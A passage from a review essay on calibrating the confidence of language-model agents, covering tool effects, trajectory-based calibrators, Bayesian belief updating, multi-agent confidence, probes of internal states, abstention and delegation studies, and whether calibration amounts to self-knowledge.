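| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so it can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Even after training, the model that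 used code was 87 percent confident in its wrong answers to the competition problems.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for calibration and compared them with temperature scaling. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.528 to 0.500, and the training lowered it to 0.303. But they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it. A very high temperature brings every confidence below 100 percent close to 0.5, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an ECE of only 0.069, because the untrained agent was right 43.1 percent of the time. A constant 0.5 would also have had a lower ECE than the trained agent in all nine combinations of model and question set in the paper. The stronger argument for the training is that it improved discrimination. In this example, it raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, while temperature scaling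 left it at 0.600.

With equal weights β on its two calibration terms, their reward equals 1 + β times the reward for accuracy and calibration that Tan and colleagues tested. The weight of the Brier score in that reward, k, is then β / (1 + β), which is always below 1, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, however low the confidence. With k = 1, right and wrong answers earn the same at zero confidence, and the agent's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3 percent.

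### A calibrator that uses the whole run

Zhang and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and estimate its chance of success from the record of its run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 features from the token probabilities. These include how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression combines the features, so HTC is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. Developers fit the weights and offset to labelled runs, with a penalty on large weights because there are few runs. A version called HTC-Reduced drops the features that help least.

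The table compares its ECE with that of the average token probability in the agent's last step, before and after temperature scaling.

| Benchmark | Last step | Last step with temperature | HTC-Reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.031 |

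On Humanity's Last Exam, the expected calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.433 whether the token probabilities were averaged over all the steps or only the last one. Zhang and colleagues object to temperature scaling because it ignores what happened during the run, but the lower limit on confidence explains the large remaining error better than their objection does.

The agent's accuracy on this benchmark can be estimated from its Brier score and ECE. If its confidence is nearly constant and too high, the Brier score is roughly ECE² + a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. Before temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.561 and ECE² was 0.471. The difference is 0.090, which implies an accuracy of about 10 percent. The scores after scaling imply the same accuracy. If confidence cannot fall below 0.5, an agent that is right 10 percent of the time has an ECE of at least about 0.40.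 The measured ECE after scaling was 0.436, just above this minimum.

HTC can go below one half because it has an offset. Platt scaling of the last-step probability also has one and would probably have removed most of the error, but the paper's baselines do not include it. A constant confidence of 0.10 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC-Reduced's 0.090. AUROC on this benchmark was 0.644 for HTC-Reduced and 0.628 for the temperature-scaled last step, so the extra features added little there. They helped more on GPQA, where AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.706, and on SimpleQA, from 0.698 to 0.752.

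Moving HTC between benchmarks confirms that its calibration depends heavily on the offset. When Zhang and colleagues trained HTC-Reduced on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC was still 0.645 but ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. The calibrator ranked the runs as well as before, but its predicted probabilities of success were far too high.

Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On GAIA, which was not among the seven, this general calibrator had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for HTC-Reduced trained on GAIA. The general calibrator's AUROC was also lower, 0.647 compared with 0.686. For all these figures, another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time. Where only a tenth of the runs succeed, grading errors at that rate could change the apparent success rate considerably.

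### A belief that develops during the task

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) comes closest to a working, calibrated version of the belief function that Lee proposed. Its agent keeps a probability distribution over possible answers, such as diagnoses or murder suspects, and updates it as it asks up to 25 questions. The distribution is over answers instead of selves, but the probability of the answer the agent gives is also its confidence that the answer is right.

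Before the conversation, a language model lists hidden features that would narrow down the answer. For a patient with headaches, one might be whether the pain is episodic or constant. The model also writes candidate questions and labels each possibility "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". A program converts these labels to weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and scales them into probabilities. It then picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after the reply. When the remaining questions look too weak to determine the answer, the model adds another feature.

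Suppose "episodic" and "constant" are equally probable at first, and the patient answers "yes" to a question where "yes" has probability 0.8 if the pain is episodic and 0.2 if it is constant. The program allows for misreading the reply by assigning 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". The reply then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if the pain is episodic and 0.32 if it is constant, so the belief in "episodic" rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Two more replies of the same kind raise it to 0.82 and then 0.906.

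To get from features to answers, the program uses

belief in answer a = Σₛ P(s) × Πⱼ P(a | sⱼ), divided by the total over all answers

Here, s is a combination of feature values, P(s) is its current probability, and sⱼ is the value of feature j. If migraine has a probability of 0.8 when the pain is episodic and 0.2 when it is constant, the belief in migraine after three replies is 0.906 × 0.8 + 0.094 × 0.2, or 0.74.

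The confidence from this calculation can be wrong for two reasons. The weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are a guess, like the scale of the distances in Lee's framework, and the calculation treats each reply as new evidence. If the three questions were the same question in different words, the belief in "episodic" should have stopped at 0.68. A temperature of 3 would correct this error, because counting the same evidence three times triples the log-odds.

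Echarghaoui and colleagues corrected the final belief over answers with leave-one-out temperature scaling, which suits a small set of cases. For each of the 140 clinical cases, they fitted the temperature to the other 139 by minimising negative log-likelihood, then applied it to the remaining case, so no case influenced its own correction.

On the clinical cases, all five language models had fitted temperatures above 1, meaning their beliefs were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 1.4 to 6.0. The three models tested on 100 detective cases were underconfident, with temperatures below 1, and the improvements were smaller. NLL and the Brier score always improved.

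The temperatures for the two tasks differed greatly. One clinical temperature was 3.9, which would lower a belief of 0.90 among four diagnoses to 0.44 if the other three were equally probable. One detective temperature was 0.465, which would raise a belief of 0.40 among five suspects to 0.67 if the other four were equally probable. Applying the clinical temperature to the detective cases would have made an underconfident agent even less confident.

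Temperature scaling can't repair every effect of badly chosen weights. When Echarghaoui and colleagues changed the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1, accuracy on the clinical cases fell from 73.6 to 52.1 percent. The weights affect which questions the agent asks and when it stops, and a correction at the end can't change either.

### The forecasting agent behind the idea

The calibration test in *BALAR* follows Murphy's (2026) *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. Murphy's agent forecasts events by searching the web for up to ten steps. At each step, a language model rewrites a short summary of the evidence and a probability, with no formula linking one probability to the next.

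In one run, an agent estimated the probability that a map website would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 after its first search and rose to 0.65 when it found the executive order behind the new name. It stayed there for several searches, then found that the site used static images that people had to edit by hand, and submitted 0.28. The name did not appear in time. Five runs on the same question averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but applying a temperature to one run does not.

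Murphy tried to correct the agent's final forecasts with Platt scaling, not temperature scaling. This brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model, though it had slightly improved an earlier model's forecasts. For many of the questions, the agent already saw market prices, which tend to be well-informed forecasts with little left to correct.

Murphy also tested an explicit form of Bayes' rule:

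final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (sum of the evidence from each step)

The number α compensates for overlapping evidence, such as two news reports based on the same announcement. In the best version α was 0.35, so each piece of evidence counted for about a third of its full weight. This is like applying a temperature of 2.9 to the evidence but not to the starting belief. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions used to test it, which should have favoured this method. Even so, its Brier score was 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the probabilities the language model wrote directly, and its ECE was also higher.

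### When belief and action differ

An agent may not act on its belief, even when that belief is calibrated. In *BALAR*, a separate call to the language model writes the final answer using the conversation and the most probable combination of features, so the written answer can differ from the most probable answer. The table shows how often each of these two answers was right.

| Cases | Model | Belief's top answer | Agent's answer |
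| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Clinical | QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Detective | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Detective | QwQ-32B | 58.0% | 51.0% |

The language model answered more accurately than the belief on the clinical cases and less accurately on the detective cases. If the average confidence of Qwen2.5-32B's belief matched the accuracy of the belief's top answer, it would still be wrong as a measure of confidence in the agent's answer. A user who read it that way would underestimate the agent's accuracy by 11 percentage points on the clinical cases and overestimate it by 16 on the detective cases. To calibrate the self-belief "my answer is right", a developer has to fit the correction to the agent's own answers.

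*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) measured agents' beliefs as they made moves in a variant of chess. Each side has a royal piece, and capturing it wins the game. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. On every turn, the language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The correct answers came afterwards from a log of the transfers.

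Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given a probability of at least 0.5 of being royal. None of the 22 pieces captured in the first batch of games was royal, and 1 of the 40 in the second was. Four other configurations, from Google and OpenAI, were right 14 to 50 percent of the time, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures.

Part of the failure comes from the game's difficulty. The opponent timed its transfers almost at random, and none of the predictors that Joshi tested reliably did better than giving every piece the same probability. The model therefore couldn't be expected to find the royal piece reliably, but it should have been less confident about where it was. Captures are also an unusual sample, because easily captured pieces are less likely to be royal. An agent could be calibrated over all its turns and still be overconfident when it captures a piece, so a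 calibration set should include enough of the moments when the agent acts.

The model's captures were also only weakly related to its stated beliefs. On 67 of the 91 turns when it listed at least two candidates for the royal piece and captured something, it captured a piece it had not listed. In one game it gave two pieces a 70 and a 20 percent chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third was royal. Someone who looked only at the result would have credited the model's judgment.

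### Confidence among several agents

Overlapping evidence is also a problem when several agents work on a task together. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies pairs of language models that exchange their reasoning before answering. If two agents give the same answer, each with confidence 0.8, and their evidence is independent, adding their log-odds gives a joint confidence of 0.94. But if one agent has only repeated the other's argument, the joint confidence should still be 0.8.

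Elahi and colleagues found that adding the log-odds made the pairs overconfident, so they multiplied the sum by a number w between 0 and 1, fitted to labelled examples. This is the same as using a temperature of 1/w. In the example, w = 0.5 brings 0.94 back to 0.8. The scaling improved ECE and the Brier score and did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

A shared temperature does not help when the less reliable agents are more confident. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) found this pattern among 18 language models on BigCodeBench, a set of difficult programming tasks. The correlation between a model's average confidence and its success rate was −0.69. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident model was right only 42 percent of the time.

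Giving each model its own temperature may not be enough either. Suppose one model says 0.95 and is right 20 percent of the time, while another says 0.80 and is right 40 percent of the time. Temperatures can lower both only to 0.5. MARGIN, Armstrong's method, multiplies each confidence by a ratio instead:

corrected confidence = stated confidence × (recent accuracy / recent average confidence)

The two models then get 0.20 and 0.40, in the right order. MARGIN keeps a separate ratio for low, medium and high confidence in each model. If a model has recently been right 60 percent of the time when its confidence averaged 0.90, a new confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60. Where a range has few results, the method leans on the model's overall ratio. (It also caps the corrected confidence at 1.)

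MARGIN updates the ratios after each result and gradually gives old results less weight, so about the last 25 in each range matter most. Armstrong ran it on easy programming tasks and then switched to BigCodeBench, using nine of the models. On BigCodeBench, ECE was 0.668 without correction and 0.130 with MARGIN. A version of Platt scaling that also updates after each result reached 0.153, so most of the improvement came from continued updating rather than MARGIN's formula. When all the methods started on BigCodeBench without any history, this version of Platt scaling did better than MARGIN.

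When all 18 models voted on an answer, weighting their votes by corrected rather than stated confidence also raised the share of BigCodeBench tasks solved from 13.9 to 27.9 percent.

These results depend on checking every model's answer, which is easy for short programs with automatic tests. When Armstrong updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each task, MARGIN's ECE after the switch to BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34, because errors in the other models' records went uncorrected. Collecting enough results is even harder with long tasks, since an agent that finishes one task a day would need almost a month to collect 25 results in a single confidence range.

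## Whether a model has information about its own accuracy

MARGIN corrects a model's confidence using a developer's record of results, so the low ECE it achieves is little evidence about the model itself. A model with a low ECE may give right and wrong answers the same confidence. If its confidence does separate them, the model may still not use it when deciding whether to answer. A model that does use its confidence may derive it from cues available to any reader of the question, such as an obscure topic, rather than from its own internal states.

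### Discrimination compared with ability

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, tends to be higher for agents that are better at the task. Psychologists adjust for this with signal detection theory, in which d′ ("d-prime") measures how well an observer tells two possibilities apart. For two-option questions and an agent with no preference for either option,

d′ = 2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 75 percent gives a d′ of 1.35, and 90 percent gives 2.56.

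An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer. It is least confident when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. Its confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.71 at a d′ of 1.35 and about 0.86 at a d′ of 2.56.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time and has a d′ of 2.56, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.71. Its meta-d′ is 1.35, so its M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.53. An M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows, and a ratio above 1 means confidence contains information the answers did not use, as when a person notices a slip just after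 making it.

### Confidence in round numbers

A model that states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 uses very little of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most frequent values made up 78 to 92 percent of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68 percent of its answers, and 79 percent of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85 percent of those answers were right.

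A temperature cannot undo this bunching, because answers that were tied stay tied.

Changing the scale to run from 0 to 20 slightly improved the M-ratio of every model tested, including GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95) and Llama 4 Maverick (from 0.82 to 0.89). A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept their reports near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

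Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence reports as well, so their M-ratios compare two cut-offs on the same confidence scale instead of comparing confidence with task performance as usual. A ratio of 0.92 does not mean that GPT-5.2's confidence captured 92 percent of the information it used to answer. The AUROCs are easier to interpret. They ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even though the reports were bunched together.

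### What internal states add to stated confidence

A model's internal activity may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether an answer will turn out right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from retrieved articles.

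The table compares the probes with stated confidence for this model and two general-purpose ones.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecasting model, the probe halved the ECE but separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated confidence did. The lower ECE is weak evidence that the model has hidden knowledge of its own accuracy, because the probe learned from thousands of graded forecasts while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Fitting a correction to the stated confidence might have lowered the ECE as much. In a separate test on competition mathematics, isotonic regression on the stated confidence of a specially trained Qwen3-8B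 gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

The GLM models' gain in AUROC is more interesting because no temperature applied to a stated yes-or-no confidence could produce it. In some runs, however, the model had already written its answer or a probability in its reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. Without those runs, GLM-4.7-Flash's gain fell from 0.099 to 0.055 and was not statistically significant, but GLM-4.5-Air's gain did not shrink and was 0.110. GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

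Probes also revealed influences that the forecasting model's written reasoning left out. The researchers removed one news article at a time and found 460 cases in which the forecast probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 percent of those 107 cases.

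Much of the forecaster's confidence seems to depend on the prompt alone. When the researchers made a larger version of the model skip its reasoning, its average stated confidence on each question was almost the same (rank correlation 0.90), and it gave its usual answer 67 percent of the time. The smaller model was right on at least 86 percent of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on at most 33 percent when they did not. An outside reader could often guess from the articles whether they contained a good candidate answer, so a probe that predicts accuracy may partly be detecting a property of the prompt.

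### Whether confidence affects abstention

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information by comparing its confidence when it had to answer with its behaviour when it could abstain. The questions came from SimpleQA, and the four options were the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one.

They fitted a temperature for each model on 1,000 questions by minimising expected calibration error (ECE), then ran the experiment on another 1,000. The fitted temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B, so both models were heavily overconfident before the correction. After it, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.046.

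When GPT-4o could abstain, it declined 56.6 percent of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of any other factor tested. Corrected confidence also predicted abstention better than uncorrected confidence. The correction divides the logits by a temperature of 4.1, which spreads out confidence values that had bunched near 1 and makes their relationship with behaviour easier to detect. The better prediction doesn't mean that the model itself performs this division.

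Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question to 69.1 percent on the questions it chose to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply an accuracy of about 94 percent on the most confident 43 percent of answers. Either GPT-4o used its confidence poorly or its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on these questions. The second explanation is plausible because the paper gives Gemma's AUROC as 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another. By the same calculation, an AUROC of 0.62 would give an accuracy of only about 73 percent. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o may have abstained because it thought every option was wrong, not because it was unsure.

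Without the intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of questions. The rate rose to 66.5 percent at the strongest setting that lowered its confidence and fell to 7.0 percent at the strongest setting that raised it. A statistical analysis attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in the confidence threshold for answering.

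Part of this result is unsurprising given the design. The researchers found the direction of activity to add by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. That direction may represent a general tendency to answer, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. The 67 percent figure has a similar weakness, because a fall in the probability of the abstain option is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

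A separate measurement gives better evidence of self-monitoring. The researchers showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than the corrected probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models, each measure predicted abstention even after accounting for the other. If abstention depended only on how strongly the model favoured one option, stated confidence should not have improved the prediction.

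GPT-4o followed an explicit threshold less well. The researchers told it to answer only when its confidence exceeded a given percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100. When its corrected confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46 percent, even though the instruction was to answer.

### Changing an answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied a related decision, whether to change an answer after receiving advice. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received either no advice or advice from another model, with a stated accuracy, that agreed or disagreed with its choice. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx" so that it had no record of its choice. They measured its confidence in its first answer using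 a temperature of 3.3, fitted on about 40,000 questions.

When Gemma was not shown its first answer and received no advice, it changed its answer more often where its confidence had been low. This is weak evidence that it used its confidence, because it was answering again with some randomness, and a model that gives two options nearly equal probability will often pick the other one the second time.

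The response to advice is more informative because Bayes' rule gives a standard for it. With two options, an agent should switch when the adviser disagrees and the agent's confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
| --- | --- | --- |
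| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50 percent accuracy on two-option questions, which is no better than chance, unless Gemma's own confidence was above 0.77. Across all adviser accuracies, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it by close to the right amount.

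When Gemma was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence in it was 0.21 higher than before, although it had received no new information. A temperature fitted to first answers would therefore leave Gemma overconfident when it is shown its earlier answer.

Confidence thus affects both abstaining and switching, but this could happen without the agent monitoring its confidence. Suppose the logit of an agent's preferred answer is ahead of its rival's by 1 on one question and by 3 on another. Advice that adds 2 to the rival's logit changes the first answer but not the second, even if the agent never assesses how confident it is. The same applies when "abstain" is one of the options for the next token.

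### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses a game designed to make a mechanical explanation less likely. A model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should delegate those.

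A model could also do well in the game by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, answer type and share of non-alphabetic characters, as well as human ratings of its difficulty where these were available. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The relationship that remains between delegating and the model's earlier results is called a partial correlation.

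Many of the 17 models had a positive partial correlation, and newer models tended to do better, but the highest was about 0.3. On a second measure, based on how evenly a model had earlier spread its probability over the options, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Few models succeeded on all four sets of questions.

The models often relied on misleading cues when deciding whether to delegate a question. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Some models, especially OpenAI's, also delegated too few questions even when their teammate was always right. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

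Ackerman tested selected models in two steps to rule out competition between the answer and the choice to delegate. The models first output only "answer" or "delegate", then saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. A model saw a question it had answered before, without its answer, was told that the answer had been wrong, and had to give a different one. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in ways that random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain. Sonnet 3.5, which had succeeded at delegating, was not among them, although Ackerman could not run all the checks on models that do not expose their token probabilities.

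### Whether another model predicts as well

No list of controls can cover every cue in a question. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it judges that state more accurately than another model can with the same outside information.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied this test to accuracy in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each would answer MMLU questions correctly. When the predictors were given Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether they were correct, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. When the predictors were given only the questions, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent accuracy.

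The last comparison cannot show whether one of the predictors has special access, because both add almost nothing to the base rate. Llama answered about 78 percent of MMLU correctly, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same as both. AUROC would be a better basis for the comparison.

Xiao and colleagues' other results are stronger evidence that outside records can replace self-access. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC for predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. It also predicted individual models' accuracy better than versions trained only on that model's answers, so much of what it learned applied to language models in general. However, Qwen3-8B had an advantage in the comparison with Llama's own confidence, because only Qwen3-8B was trained on graded answers.

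Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded the internal states of three models of similar size as the models processed questions. They then trained probes to predict whether one of the models would answer each question correctly, using either that model's own states or another model's. Both kinds of probe received the same training. On the full sets of questions, probes that used a model's own states were not consistently more accurate than those that used another model's.

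The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. A model's own states predicted its success on these questions better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

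The advantage was small. With a larger model added to the comparison, the researchers' figures for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA imply an AUROC of about 0.53 using its own states and 0.50 using the best outsider's. The test also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because when exactly one model is right, any sign of the outsider's own success is misleading about the other model. That disadvantage arises only if the outsider's states contain information specific to the outsider, so the gap is still evidence that such information exists. But it does not show that a model's own states predict its accuracy much better than an outsider's do in ordinary use.

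A model may have better access to other aspects of its behaviour than to its accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answers. Predicting whether a model will be right is a different task, because it depends on facts outside the model.

### Limited self-monitoring or learned cues

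On the deflationary reading, a model has learned which kinds of question tend to be hard and lowers its confidence on them, as an observer with the same experience would. This explains why outsiders predict a model's accuracy so well and why models delegate questions that only look difficult. It also fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than answers about "capable AI agents in general" did. It explains less well the factual questions on which two models disagree, because the question is the same and only the models differ.

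Limited self-monitoring would naturally explain the difference between facts and mathematics. Whether a model can recall a singer's birthplace depends on what it retained from training, and its internal states may reflect whether the recall succeeded. The difficulty of an equation, by contrast, can mostly be judged from the equation itself. Ackerman's results fit this account less well, because models delegated no more skilfully on factual questions than on scientific reasoning. The models may have had information about their recall without using it, or the science questions may also have depended on remembered facts.

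The evidence suggests that a model's information about its own accuracy is mostly public, with a small contribution from self-monitoring. Stated confidence and answer probabilities each help predict abstention, which also supports this, though both could reflect cues in the question that the researchers did not measure.

An experiment could separate the two readings more cleanly by changing the model and keeping the questions the same. A developer could train a model to forget randomly chosen facts, without telling it which ones, and then ask how confident it is about them. If the model's confidence depends only on how hard a question looks, that confidence should stay the same. If the model monitors its own recall, its confidence should fall on the forgotten facts but not on similar facts it still remembers.

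## Whether a calibrated self-belief amounts to knowledge

A developer can calibrate an agent that has no special insight into itself. It is tempting to say that such an agent, once calibrated, knows how accurate it is. The argument would run as follows:

1. The agent's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. A reliable match of this kind makes the agent's belief about its accuracy justified.
3. So a calibrated agent knows how accurate it is.

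The argument relies on the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief, with premise 1 covering truth and premise 2 covering justification. Premise 2 also relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain why.

### The same answers in different groups

Suppose an agent gives 200 answers, each with a confidence of 0.70, and gets 140 right. The table sorts the right answers by the subject and length of the question.

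| | Short questions | Long questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Chemistry | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| All | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated overall, within each subject and within each question length. Yet it is right 90 percent of the time on short geography questions and 50 percent on long ones. Every answer belongs to many classes with different accuracies, and nothing about the answer determines which class's accuracy to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

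One could select the cases that are alike in every relevant respect and call their frequency the true probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubts that this selection means much in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on it. It is also odd to judge one belief by how the agent does on other questions. If the agent had got 40 more of those questions wrong, its confidence of 0.70 in this answer would count as overconfident, although nothing about this answer had changed. Levinstein, in *Accuracy Uncomposed*, calls calibration a "perniciously global property".

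A partial reply is to require multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups of questions at once. The developer lists the groups and looks for one where confidence and accuracy differ by more than, say, 0.05 at some confidence level. The developer then changes the confidence of those answers to their observed accuracy and repeats the search. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it affects times the square of the gap. For example, if short geography questions make up a quarter of the answers, raising confidence on them from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Groups can overlap, so correcting one may disturb the calibration of another, but the search must end because the Brier score cannot fall below zero.

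Correcting all four groups in the table lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and improves discrimination, but the search only finds errors in groups on the list. If the list had included the two subjects and the two lengths but not their combinations, the search would have found nothing wrong. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and at 250 answers each the developer would need about 250,000 graded answers. If each group is a single answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, so an agent is calibrated only if it is always certain whether its answer is correct and is never wrong about that. Premise 1 can therefore be true for a stated list of groups, but not for every possible grouping.

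### Calibration without knowing the subject

Premise 2 is doubtful if an agent can be calibrated without understanding what it forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can do this by treating forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather.

A forecaster who never randomises loses this game, because Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 0.5. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) starts from the usual version of the game, in which Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the result of a random draw. This exception lets the forecaster win. For example, the forecaster can toss a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Nature must choose the weather before the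 coin lands, so it cannot make it rain only on the days with the lower forecast. If it rains on about half the days, both forecasts are nearly right, and if it rains more often, the forecaster moves to a higher pair.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof for the general case. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, this would keep the expected calibration score, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, at or below 1/k. By the minimax theorem, going first is no disadvantage in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that does as well without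 knowing Nature's.

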